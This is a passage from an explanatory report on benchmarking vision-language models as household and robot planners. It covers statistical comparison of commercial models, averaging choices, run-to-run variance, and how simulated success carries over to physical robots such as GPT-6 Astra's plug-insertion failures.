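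None of this shows that the model would plan well in an unfamiliar domain, because the training and test tasks share a simulator, a set of skills and the same sort of chores. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method in industrial or outdoor settings. A builder could measure how much of the benefit carries over by testing the model before and after training in a second environment that supplied no training data:

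Transfer = gain in the new environment ÷ gain in the training environment

For example, if the model improved from 10% to 25% in a simulated workshop, the transfer would be 15 ÷ 60.7, or about 25%. Transfer can be incomplete even within one simulator, as it was when Yuan and colleagues tested their trained model on new tasks and scenes.

Shi and colleagues also ran two commercial models under their stricter conditions. GPT-4o fell from 56.3% to 26%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 64.0% to 57.3%. GPT-4o's drop cannot be assigned to either of two changes made at once: the feedback was removed, and the way the model issued its plans went from what Shi and colleagues describe as open loop to closed loop. Yang and colleagues had found that removing feedback alone lowered GPT-4o's score on the plain instructions by 10 points. Under the stricter conditions, that score fell by 34 points,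 from 64% to 30%.

### When prior knowledge is good planning

A defender of these models could reply that people also plan from experience, as when someone looking for milk in an unfamiliar house opens the fridge first. On this view, a robot that completes a chore with its camera covered has shown useful knowledge rather than cheated.

The reply is right as long as the knowledge holds where the robot will work and the robot abandons it when the evidence disagrees. Suppose that cups are in the cabinet in 80% of homes. One robot always goes to the cabinet and never looks elsewhere. Another looks first but makes some mistakes, and succeeds 85% of the time wherever the cups are:

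| Robot | Cups in the cabinet | Cups elsewhere | All homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cabinet | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Looks first | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The overall scores are only five points apart, even though the first robot fails in every unusual home. A benchmark should therefore include enough unusual cases to report them separately. The best planner would start with the cabinet and look elsewhere if it found no cups there.

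The defence is weaker for memorised positions. A robot that will always work in one kitchen may reasonably memorise it, but the coordinates of a salad dressing bottle there are useless in another kitchen. The defence also fails when the knowledge comes from prompt text that a real robot would not have. If a builder presents a score as evidence of visual ability, a high score with blank images refutes that claim, even if the plans were sensible.

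The following table lists the tests for a household planner. The expected drops assume that the model sees, reads and plans as intended.

| Test | Expected drop | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Blank images, text unchanged | Large | No drop: text, feedback or everyday knowledge is enough |
| No text about hidden objects | Small, with more steps spent searching | Large drop: the model relied on the text and cannot search |
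| Empty instruction | Down to the level of guessing | Small drop: the scene gives the task away |
| New instruction, same scene | Little or none | Robot does the old task: it has memorised which task goes with the scene |
| Reworded instruction | Little or none | Large drop: the model depends on particular phrases |
| Target object moved | Little, if it is still easy to find | Robot goes to the old place: memorised layout |
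| Target object removed | Task becomes impossible; robot should search, then report this | Robot acts as if the object were there: it is not checking the image |
| Misleading views added | Small | Large drop: the model cannot pick out the relevant image, or struggles with several |
| Two familiar tasks combined | Down to the product of the separate rates | Much larger drop: weak planning, or an unfamiliar starting position |
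| New environment after training | Some loss, with a clear gain over the untrained model | No gain: training taught only the original environment |

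## Comparing commercial models

Many gaps between neighbouring models in a benchmark table are small enough to be due to chance, and some of the larger ones depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. Readers usually want to know which company's model is best, but the order of the models in the table doesn't reliably show this.

### Three models in 2024

Zhang and colleagues ran their method with three commercial models on the five DKPROMPT chores. Because they published the number of trials as well as the percentages, anyone can check how much the scores mean. These are successful trials out of all trials:

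| Chore | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil water | 12/18 | 7/20 | 5/20 |
| Bring in bottles | 18/20 | 14/20 | 12/28 |
| Cook a frozen pie | 14/23 | 6/20 | 4/14 |
| Halve an egg | 15/20 | 9/20 | 10/20 |
| Store firewood | 8/20 | 8/20 | 3/13 |
| All trials | 67/101 (66.3%) | 44/100 (44.0%) | 34/95 (35.8%) |
| Average of the five chores | 66.5% | 44.0% | 33.9% |
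| 95% interval, all trials | 57–75% | 35–54% | 27–46% |

The two averages differ because some chores had more trials than others. Claude 3 Opus had 28 trials of the bottle chore, its second best, but only 13 of the firewood chore, its worst, so counting every trial equally raises its score by two points. Gemini 1.5 Pro had 20 trials of each chore, so its two averages are identical.

The last row gives Wilson confidence intervals. For a success rate p observed in n trials, the interval is:

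(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval covers roughly the true success rates compatible with the observed result. The simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable in small samples. If a model fails all 20 trials, the simpler formula gives an interval containing only zero, whereas the Wilson interval extends from zero to 16%.

GPT-4 Turbo clearly leads Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gap is 22 points with a margin of error of about 13, so the true lead is probably between 9 and 36 points. Gemini leads Claude by 8 points with a margin of about 14, so Claude could easily be better.

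Results on single chores are much less informative. The confidence interval for 8 successes in 20 trials runs from 22% to 61%, so Claude's one-trial advantage over Gemini on the egg chore is not evidence that it is better at that chore. Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-4 "consistently performs better" than the other two models, but it tied with Gemini on the firewood chore.

The table is evidence only that GPT-4 Turbo did best with this prompt, in this simulator, in 2024. Zhang and colleagues originally built their method with GPT-4, so the question templates and the instruction about when to answer "skip" may suit it better than its rivals. All three models are now several generations old, so their order can't be used to rank the same companies' current models.

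### Ten models in 2026

The planning part of the Embodied Agent Arena is a much more recent comparison. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues gave ten models the same 157 tasks, with one episode per task. The tasks come from six sources, and three of these supply no camera images. ScienceWorld (73 tasks) is a text game about school science experiments, VirtualHome (21) uses symbolic descriptions of a home, and DiscoveryWorld (10) supplies structured text. The other 53 tasks, from ALFRED, ALFWorld and HumanCLAW, are visual. The last two columns below split the source-by-source results accordingly:

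| Model | All 157 tasks | 95% interval | 104 text or symbolic tasks | 53 visual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 126 (80.3%) | 73–86% | 94 (90%) | 32 (60%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 110 (70.1%) | 62–77% | 78 (75%) | 32 (60%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 (63.7%) | 56–71% | 86 (83%) | 14 (26%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76 (48.4%) | 41–56% | 61 (59%) | 15 (28%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 (48.4%) | 41–56% | 67 (64%) | 9 (17%) |
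| GPT-6 Sol | 70 (44.6%) | 37–52% | 61 (59%) | 9 (17%) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 58 (36.9%) | 30–45% | 51 (49%) | 7 (13%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 49 (31.2%) | 24–39% | 42 (40%) | 7 (13%) |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 30 (19.1%) | 14–26% | 24 (23%) | 6 (11%) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 30 (19.1%) | 14–26% | 26 (25%) | 4 (8%) |

#### Overlapping intervals

The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon overlap between 73% and 77%, but this does not mean that the difference between the models could be chance. For their true rates to be equal within that range, one measured rate would have to be too high and the other too low, which is less likely than either error alone.

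Since both models attempted the same tasks, there is a better test. Huang and colleagues report that the two models together completed 137 different tasks, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Gemini 4 Argon succeeded | Gemini 4 Argon failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra succeeded | 99 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra failed | 11 | 20 |

Astra and Gemini had the same result on 119 tasks, so only the other 38 help show which is better. Of those, Astra completed 27 and Gemini 11. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 70 times, according to McNemar's test. Astra's overall lead is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 7.5. Treating the scores as coming from two separate sets of tasks would widen the margin to 9.5.

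#### Where the lead comes from

Astra completed 16 more tasks than Gemini 4 Argon, 12 in ScienceWorld and 4 in DiscoveryWorld, neither of which uses a camera. The two models tied on VirtualHome. On the visual tasks, Astra led in ALFRED (15 to 14) and HumanCLAW (3 to 2), but Gemini led in ALFWorld (16 to 14), so neither had a net lead.

Huang and colleagues made a similar check by removing ScienceWorld and VirtualHome. On the remaining 63 tasks, Astra fell to 66.7%, Gemini 4 Argon to 60.3% and Fable to 33.3%. Astra and Gemini tie if DiscoveryWorld, where Astra completed all ten tasks and Gemini completed six, is also removed.

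The tie does not prove that the models are equally good at visual planning. With 53 tasks each, the margin of error on the difference is almost 19 points if the scores are treated as separate samples. Dividing up results after seeing them is also risky, because someone who tries enough subsets will eventually find one in which the leader loses. Dividing tasks by whether they include images is easier to defend than most splits, since a benchmark for VLMs should test vision.

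Claude Fable 5.1 did somewhat better than Gemini 4 Argon on the text tasks but completed fewer than half as many visual tasks, a gap far too large to be due to chance. It completed 24 more tasks than Claude Opus 5.5 overall, but one fewer visual task. The 63.7% is therefore misleading for anyone choosing a planner for a robot with a camera.

#### Tasks that do not separate the models

Eight of the 157 tasks, seven of them from VirtualHome, were completed by all ten models. No model completed any of these fifteen: the eight sitting tasks, one task with a television, four household chores and two science experiments. These 23 tasks affect the models' scores but not their ranking. Only one or two models completed each of another 39 tasks, 20 of which come from ALFRED or ALFWorld.

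Similar tasks cause a less visible problem. Sixteen of the ScienceWorld tasks are versions of one experiment, measuring friction on an inclined plane with named surfaces. Astra completed 15 of them and Gemini 4 Argon 11, so this one experiment supplies a quarter of Astra's lead. A model that has worked out the method will probably succeed on most versions, which means that the 16 results are not 16 independent pieces of evidence. A common correction is:

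Effective number of tasks = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of similar tasks and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ were 0.5, the 16 friction tasks would provide about as much information as two independent tasks. The intervals in the table don't account for this correlation, so they are somewhat too narrow.

#### Code errors and speed

In the Arena's planning tasks, the models act by writing Python, so a low score may reflect coding errors as well as poor planning. Opus 5.5 had a code error in 105 of its 157 episodes, and Astra in only one. These errors appear to explain only part of Opus's low score, since it completed 48 of the 105 episodes with an error (46%) and 28 of the 52 without one (54%). Its completion rate in error-free episodes was still much lower than Astra's average, although those episodes may have involved different kinds of tasks.

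The models also differ in speed. The median planning episode lasted 232 seconds for Astra, 160 for Gemini 4 Argon, 110 for Fable and 62 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed the same number of tasks as Opus 5.5, whose median was 136 seconds. These times include failed episodes, so a model that stops early appears fast. DeepSeek's model had the shortest median, 57 seconds, and failed more than two-thirds of its tasks.

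### How averaging changes the leader

In the Arena's manipulation tasks, where the model controls a robot's arm and gripper, the leader depends on how the results are averaged. Opus 5.5 completed 87 of 182 tasks (47.8%) and Gemini 4 Argon completed 80 (44.0%). The tasks come from 13 sources that contribute very different numbers of tasks. If each source counts equally, Gemini leads by 47.4% to 44.5%.

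For B sources, where source b has n_b tasks and the model's success rate on it is M_b, the two averages are:

Average over episodes = Σ n_b M_b ÷ Σ n_b

Average over sources = Σ M_b ÷ B

The largest source, RoboTwin, has 50 tasks for robots with two arms. It makes up 27% of the first average but only 8% of the second:

| Source | Tasks | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Weight by episode | Weight by source |
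|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | 50 | 23 | 14 | 27% | 8% |
| VLABench | 25 | 19 | 16 | 14% | 8% |
| CLIPort | 18 | 11 | 7 | 10% | 8% |
| CALVIN | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5% | 8% |
| RLBench | 10 | 3 | 8 | 5% | 8% |
| RoboCasa | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5% | 8% |
| Seven others | 59 | 30 | 29 | 32% | 54% |
| Total | 182 | 87 | 80 | 100% | 100% |

Opus did better on the three largest sources and Gemini on the next three, while the two performed almost equally on the other seven. Without RoboTwin, Gemini would lead by 66 tasks to 64.

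Neither average is correct in general. An average over episodes weights sources by the number of tasks the collection's creators included, which may be high for RoboTwin only because it had 50 ready to use. An average over sources gives small sources a lot of influence. One more success in robosuite, which has five tasks, would raise a model's average by 1.5 points, ten times as much as one more success in RoboTwin. A builder who knows what the robot will do at work can set the weights to match. Otherwise, it's best to publish both averages and the results for each source.

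The choice matters less than it seems, because the gaps are 4 and 3 points and the margins of error are roughly 10 and 8. The data do not establish that either Opus or Gemini 4 Argon is better at manipulation. Astra, with 76 successes, is not clearly behind them, and it had tighter limits on at least one source, CALVIN, where it could use only 20 rounds per episode while the other two could use up to 40.

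Astra's lead in planning depends less on how the scores are averaged. Weighting the six planning sources equally gives Astra 75.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.3%, nearly the same gap as before. But half of those sources have no images, so this average would not have shown the tie on visual tasks.

### One run or several

Each planning and manipulation score in the Arena comes from a single run. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a rerun could therefore produce a different score. The Arena's 220 spatial questions give some idea of how much this matters, because Huang and colleagues ran most models on them five times:

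| Model | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 0.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 1.0 points |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 68.9% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 5.1 points |

A single run of Opus 5.5 could easily have scored 62% or 73%, placing it well behind the other three models or ahead of them all. Averaging R runs divides this variation by √R, so five runs reduced the uncertainty in Opus's average to about 2.3 points. Gemini 4 Argon was so consistent that one run would almost have been enough, but a builder can't know in advance how consistent a model will be.

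All five runs used the same 220 questions, and another 220 of the same kind might have suited a different model. For a score near 70%, that choice of questions adds a margin of error of about 6 points, which can be reduced by adding questions but not by repeating the test.

Claude Fable 5.1 failed all ten RoboCasa tasks in the main evaluation. In a supplementary recording, it succeeded at one of them, opening a kitchen drawer, after 20 rounds. The settings may have differed, but the change in outcome hints that single-episode results can be unstable.

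Single runs also make it hard to tell whether two models have complementary strengths. Astra alone completed 126 planning tasks, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon together completed 137, and all ten models together completed 142. Gemini added 11 tasks to Astra's total, but a second run of Astra would probably also complete some of the tasks that its first run failed. To judge whether a robot should use both models, one would need to compare one run of each with two runs of Astra, and Astra was run only once. A robot using both would also need some way of knowing which model to trust on which task.

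### Answering questions about plans

*Plan-Bench*, also from October 2026, produces a very different-looking ranking. Its 699 questions are about images, and the models never act. It tested 28 models, including five that its developers class as commercial. Their scores in percent are:

| Model | Spatial questions (259) | Temporal questions (210) | Multi-step planning (230) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
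| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.4 | 78.1 | 81.7 | 75.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.5 | 78.6 | 63.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | 69.5 | 73.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5 | 49.1 | 63.5 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 39.8 | 57.1 | 43.9 | 46.4 |

With 699 questions, each overall score has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. Qwen3.8-Max's 9-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is clear, but its 5-point lead over Kimi-K3 is borderline and comes mostly from one type of question.

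That type is rearrangement planning, in which the model must find the moves that turn one arrangement of objects into another. Qwen3.8-Max answered 58% of the 50 rearrangement questions correctly and Kimi-K3 answered 10%, a difference of 24 questions out of a total lead of 33. On the other 649 questions, Qwen3.8-Max scored 76.3% and Kimi-K3 scored 74.9%. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B answered 66% of the rearrangement questions correctly, and Kimi-K3 did well on most other kinds of planning. Kimi-K3's 10% may therefore reflect a specific misunderstanding, such as how to describe a move, more than a general weakness. Reading its 45 wrong answers would show which explanation is right.

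#### Is this a reversal?

Qwen 3.8 Max came seventh in planning in the Arena, behind models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but first in *Plan-Bench*, ahead of models from all three companies. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the order reverses when models have to act.

The Arena tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, while *Plan-Bench* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Of the five commercial models in the table, only Qwen3.8-Max was also in the Arena, so the two studies cannot show that any two of these models switched order. Newer competing models alone could explain why Qwen's position fell.

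The Arena's own results include a reversal of this kind. Qwen 3.8 Max beat GPT-6 Sol on the spatial questions, 68.9% to 60.7%, but lost in manipulation, 9.3% to 19.8% (17 tasks to 36). Both differences are larger than chance would readily explain. Qwen 3.8 Max also completed 12 fewer planning tasks than GPT-6 Sol, though that gap is within the margin of error. It nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on the spatial questions but completed fewer than half as many planning tasks.

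This is partly because Qwen often made syntax errors in the manipulation tasks, which would not show up in a benchmark that only asks questions. Still, the model's high score on questions about scenes was a poor predictor of how well it would control a robot through this interface.

### Names and versions

Two studies published in the same month tested different generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Results like these go out of date quickly, and a company or product name alone doesn't identify which model a study tested.

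Zhang and colleagues list the model identifiers they used in 2024: "gpt-4-turbo", "gemini-1.5-pro" and "claude-3-opus-20240229". Only the last contains a date. An undated name may be an alias, which the provider can switch to a newer model, so someone who repeats the test under the same name may get a different model.

For the Arena's DeepSeek result, Huang and colleagues used the identifier "deepseek-flash", which they note is not a fixed version. They tested it on 18 and 19 October 2026, one or two days after DeepSeek updated the model behind it. Because they recorded the dates, readers know that the score belongs to the 17 October release. Without the dates, nobody could tell whether a different score in a later rerun came from randomness, a new model or a change in the benchmark.

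How researchers access a model can also matter. DeepSeek's model and the two Qwen 3.5 models in the Arena have published weights, so other researchers can keep a copy and test it years later. The published weights for Qwen 3.8 Max handle only text, so Huang and colleagues had to use the company's online service to give it images. A team that downloaded those weights would not have the system they tested, even though it has the same name.

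### Scores over time

Comparing old and new scores is also difficult because benchmarks and their software change along with the models. The EmbodiedBench scores that Yang and colleagues published in 2025 are a useful reference point. On tasks from ALFRED, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.0% and GPT-4o scored 56.3%.

The Arena also uses tasks from ALFRED. Of 20 tasks, Astra completed 15 (75%), Gemini 4 Argon 14 (70%), and GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 three each (15%). These scores are probably a poor measure of progress since 2025. The top two would suggest modest progress, but the same comparison would imply, implausibly, that GPT-4o is nearly four times as good as GPT-6 Sol.

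The two tests use different tasks, prompts and limits, so neither the apparent progress nor the apparent decline measures how the models have changed.

Measuring progress requires running old and new models under the same conditions. AsgardBench did so with two OpenAI models. GPT-5.2's success rate was about three times GPT-4o's, which is much better evidence of improvement than scores obtained under different conditions. *Plan-Bench* allows a similar comparison within one family of open models. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 17.9%, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which is about the same size, scored 49.2%. The score rose from 55.9% for Qwen3.5-27B to 62.2% for Qwen3.8-27B.

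Including one or two old models in every new table connects it to earlier results with little extra effort. This is possible only while the old models remain available, which is another reason to include some with published weights.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

The number of tasks required rises steeply as the difference shrinks. The table below assumes that the models succeed about 75% of the time and that the builder wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 95% confidence level. For the last column, it also assumes that the models have different results on 24% of tasks, as Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did:

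| True difference | Tasks per model, separate sets | Tasks, same set for both |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 75 | 45 |
| 10 points | 295 | 190 |
| 5 points | 1,180 | 760 |

DKPROMPT's roughly 100 trials per model were enough to detect GPT-4 Turbo's 22-point lead. The Arena's 157 planning tasks are slightly too few to reliably detect a 10-point difference, and its 53 visual tasks are enough to detect only very large ones. No planning test in this section is big enough to detect a 5-point difference, except perhaps *Plan-Bench* as a whole.

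Comparing more models produces more false alarms. Ten models form 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, on average two or three pairs would differ "significantly" at the 95% level. A builder who wants to compare two particular models should name them before the test. Otherwise, the builder needs a stricter threshold, such as the permitted 5% error rate divided by the number of pairs.

### A checklist for claiming that one model beats another

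1. Both models attempt the same tasks from the same starting states, with the same schedule of random failures. The published results include the outcome of every task, so that others can count where the models disagree.
2. The builder fixes the number of trials in advance and makes it equal for every model and task. Stopping early when a model is doing well or badly biases the result.
3. Each model gets the same care with its prompt and the same budget.
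4. Each model runs at least three times, preferably five, and the report gives the spread between runs.
5. The report gives an interval for the difference between the models, and not only for each score. If that interval includes zero, the claim has to wait for more tasks.
6. The builder chooses the main average before seeing the scores and publishes the results for each source. For a VLM, visual tasks need a score of their own.
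7. The report names the exact model identifier, the dates of the test and the reasoning setting. If the identifier is an alias, it also names the release behind it.
8. The claim names the benchmark and the kind of task.

By these standards, the Arena results support the claim that GPT-6 Astra completed more planning tasks than Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Each model was run only once, and the entire net difference came from tasks without images, so the results do not show that Astra is the better robot planner.

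## Whether simulated success carries over to real robots

The planner that performs best in a simulator may not be the best in a real kitchen, or even usable there. DKPROMPT reports only one demonstration on a physical robot, so it gives no real-world success rate. Researchers ran much larger physical tests in the autumn of 2026. In one, a model that had nearly solved several simulated benchmarks succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects, but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

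### What skill-based simulation leaves out

A simulator that puts the knife straight into the gripper skips most of what can go wrong in a real grasp. Some of these problems belong to the software that moves the arm, but others are the planner's responsibility:

| Left out | Example in the egg chore | Does it concern the planner? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The knife twists in the gripper when it meets the egg | No, if separate software controls the cut |
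| Timing | A pan keeps heating while the model computes its next action | Yes |
| Sensor noise | Steam or glare hides whether the egg is in two halves | Yes, if the planner reads images |
| Irreversible damage | The egg rolls off the counter and breaks | Yes, because the planner can choose a safer order or stop |
| Cost | Each attempt takes computation, staff time and wear on the motors | Partly, because the planner chooses how many attempts to make |

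A planning score measured with ready-made skills is not meant to cover physical contact, so a failed plug insertion does not contradict a high score. The other omissions are harder to justify. For example, DKPROMPT's list of situations includes dropped cups but not broken ones, so its evaluation does not penalize a planner for careless handling of cups.

Simulators can reproduce some of the problems real robots face. Xinzhiyuan (新智元) reports in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that the simulated platform RoboColiseum tests models with noisy images and a partly covered lens. All four language models scored lower under these conditions, with GPT-6.1 Sol's score falling the most and Claude Opus 5.5's the least. In a separate test, removing feedback on how far each movement had missed its target lowered success at following instructions from 90% to 80% and lengthened the average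 run from 33 to 58 minutes. A benchmark whose simulated skills always end exactly where they should would not reveal this dependence on feedback.

### GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks

Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks and eight physical robots, under very different conditions. Their report, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, published by SenseNova, is the broadest comparison of simulated and physical results for one model.

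In most of the simulated tests, the model first studied example runs of the task. It then wrote itself a package of notes, reference movements and code, which stayed fixed during testing. The model started each episode with no memory of the others. On the robot-arm benchmarks, it moved the gripper by short distances instead of calling skills such as "grasp". If it had not succeeded within the usual number of steps, it could continue the same episode for up to ten times as many.

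These are the success rates on seven of the benchmarks, in percent:

| Benchmark | Best earlier result | GPT-6 Astra, usual steps | GPT-6 Astra, up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ (chains of skills in clutter) | 82.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO-PRO (changed tasks and positions) | 92.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| RoboLab (no example runs available) | 42.9 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| RoboDojo (two arms, some precise work) | 31.4 | 27.6 | 81.9 |
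| Bench2Dex (robot hands) | 25.5 | 25.6 | 61.5 |
| BEHAVIOR (household chores) | 14.8 | 37.0 | – |
| LHPR-VLN (long navigation) | 5.3 | 25.4 | 28.9 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 794 of 800 LIBERO-PRO episodes, which is impressive because earlier models had failed badly when objects moved. Its notes for this benchmark contained no coordinates or action sequences to copy, so a memorised movement cannot explain the result. It still had trouble putting a mug in a microwave when the layout changed, succeeding in three of ten attempts at the usual limit and seven at the longer one.

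The 100% score on LIBERO-Long++ is weaker evidence of how the model would perform on a real robot. In that test, the model received feedback on the poses of individual objects, which it did not receive in the LIBERO-PRO test. A physical robot would have to estimate those poses from its sensors.

Example runs and extra steps also account for much of the performance. On four tasks from SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark, studying example runs raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. Extra steps nearly tripled the success rate on RoboDojo. When packing objects into a box, the model succeeded in none of five episodes at the usual step limit and three of five at the longer one. The longer episodes took nine and a half hours on average and used 99 million tokens, or about $99 by Cai, Wu and colleagues' rule of thumb.

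### The same model on eight robots

The physical tests included single and paired arms, robot hands, two wheeled robots and a humanoid. GPT-6 Astra had no example runs and no ready-made skills for picking, placing or inserting. People gave it written information such as joint limits and camera positions, and on some robots advice about where to grip an object. It normally had 60 minutes per trial. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged the outcome without relying on the model's report that it had finished.

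The intervals in this table use the same Wilson formula as the comparison of commercial models:

| Task | Successful trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place rigid objects | 17/18 | 74–99% |
| Fold cloth on one of the arms | 2/4 | 15–85% |
| Insert a plug, on three robots | 0/11 | 0–26% |
| Navigate and search on a wheeled robot | 9/23 | 22–59% |
| Pick up and drop an object with the humanoid | 2/3 | 21–94% |
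| Turn, approach and stop with the humanoid | 3/3 | 44–100% |

The difference between rigid objects and plugs is far too large to be due to chance. The humanoid results are evidence that the model can operate that robot, but three trials are too few to estimate how reliably. Cloth folding counted as a success whenever the robot completed the task, because the team had no common standard for neatness.

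Cai, Wu and colleagues describe the result of 17 out of 18 as matching simulation. That is fair for simple placement, but the wider gap between the simulated and physical results has several causes. Besides using a real robot, the physical trials removed the example runs, replaced the step limit with a time limit and used different tasks. In RoboLab, GPT-6 Astra completed only 57% of its simulated episodes without example runs, so removing them, rather than physics, probably explains some of the loss.

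A cleaner test would run the same tasks in simulation and on real robots, with the same information and time limit. The remaining difference in results would be a much better measure of the simulator's errors.

#### Why extra attempts help less on a real robot

Repeated attempts are free in most simulators, apart from the computation. On a real robot, any attempt may end the trial. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, ruins the trial with probability d, and otherwise leaves everything as it was. The chance of success within n attempts is:

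P(n) = s ÷ (s + d) × [1 − (1 − s − d)ⁿ]

With a 20% chance of success per attempt, this gives:

| Chance that an attempt ruins the trial | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 59% | 89% |
| 10% | 20% | 51% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 44% | 50% |

A robot that can safely try ten times succeeds in 89% of trials. If each attempt is as likely to ruin the trial as to succeed, the success rate cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts the robot makes. A time limit that allows only four attempts lowers the success rate further.

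Hardware faults interrupted trials on the physical robots, and GPT-6 Astra could not recover from them. Two of the three plug trials on one arm ended in a joint collision fault. On another arm, the gripper touched the table while folding thin cloth and triggered a protective stop. One robot hand reached 62°C during repeated grasps, which interrupted the attempt, and an overheated torso ended both runs of a flower-collecting task.

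The longer limit improved results the most on RoboDojo's precision tasks, which include plugging in a charger. A simulated score that depends on many small corrections is therefore an especially poor guide to precise work on a real arm.

### Planning, monitoring and control failures

A failed trial counts against the whole system, but the remedy depends on which part failed. A planning failure is a poor choice of what to do. Monitoring failures leave the model with a wrong or outdated picture of the scene, and control failures occur when the robot does not carry out a reasonable action. The descriptions that Cai, Wu and colleagues give allow a rough division:

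| Type | In simulation | On physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The robot opened a fridge from a spot where the door blocked its other arm | Without prepared ways to grasp, the model completed no grasp with one pair of robot hands |
| Monitoring | The model took a mug's handle overlapping a peg in the image as proof that the mug was hanging | One arm's camera could not see the mouth of a vase, and the flower fell beside it |
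| Control | A peg slipped from the robot's grasp and fell out of reach | Contact with a table stopped the arm while it was folding cloth |

Some failures could belong to more than one category. The robot failed all three grasping trials on its own but succeeded in all three when people supplied the missing grasps, so the model either chose bad hand positions or could not turn good ones into finger movements. If both setups were equally good, a difference this large in favor of the human-supplied grasps would occur about once in 20 times. The plug insertions, which failed in all 11 trials, probably belong mostly under control because they need precise contact, but the model may also have misjudged where the socket was.

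Planning tests should include cameras because choosing where to look is part of open-world planning, and a simulator that supplies hidden facts as text removes the need to do it. In the flower task, a two-armed robot had to put a flower in a vase, but the hand holding the stem blocked its own view. GPT-6 Astra moved the free arm until its camera could see into the vase, then put the flower in.

On a real robot, a VLM may also misjudge whether it has succeeded. Cai, Wu and colleagues cite *FailBench*, where the best VLMs reached only 60% balanced accuracy at recognising whether contact-heavy assembly tasks had succeeded. Balanced accuracy weights successes and failures equally, so guessing would score 50%. DKPROMPT's simulator reports perfectly whether an object is in the robot's hand, and replacing that report with a VLM's answer would probably lead to more mistakes.

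#### A kitchen that does not wait

Most simulators pause while the model computes. On RoboDojo, the usual limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, but the computation took 55 minutes on average. On the physical humanoid, GPT-6 Astra spent about 90% of each run computing its next action. In a one-hour run, that would leave six minutes for everything else, and a model ten times as fast would finish the same run in about 11 minutes.

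To test the effect of such delays, the researchers built a simulated apartment in which time keeps passing while the model chooses its next action. One task was to cook an egg. GPT-6 Astra monitored the egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner when the egg had set. But each decision took several seconds, and the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, by which time the egg was charred. Because the test was simulated, it is evidence about delay rather than about physical cooking.

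The burnt egg is partly a planning failure, because a planner that allowed for its own delay could have turned off the burner early. In another episode, the robot opened the fridge to put away milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. The door was closed by the end, so a check of the final state would have missed this. The apartment tests consist of a few examples without success rates, but they show that a simulator can test timing if it runs without pausing.

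### Other tests from late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, a test on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. A month earlier, the company had tested models on physical robot arms in AA-Robotics v0.1. Because the two tests use different robots, comparing their scores would not show how well simulated skill carries over to real robots.

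The humanoid test has ten tasks, including playing a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants. Each model practises every task five times and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then faces ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details, each starting from a fresh copy of those files. The overall score gives partial credit:

| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 episodes |
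|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of three tasks: playing the piano, using an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. Every model reached the goal in every navigation episode. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of the other 60 episodes. All models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

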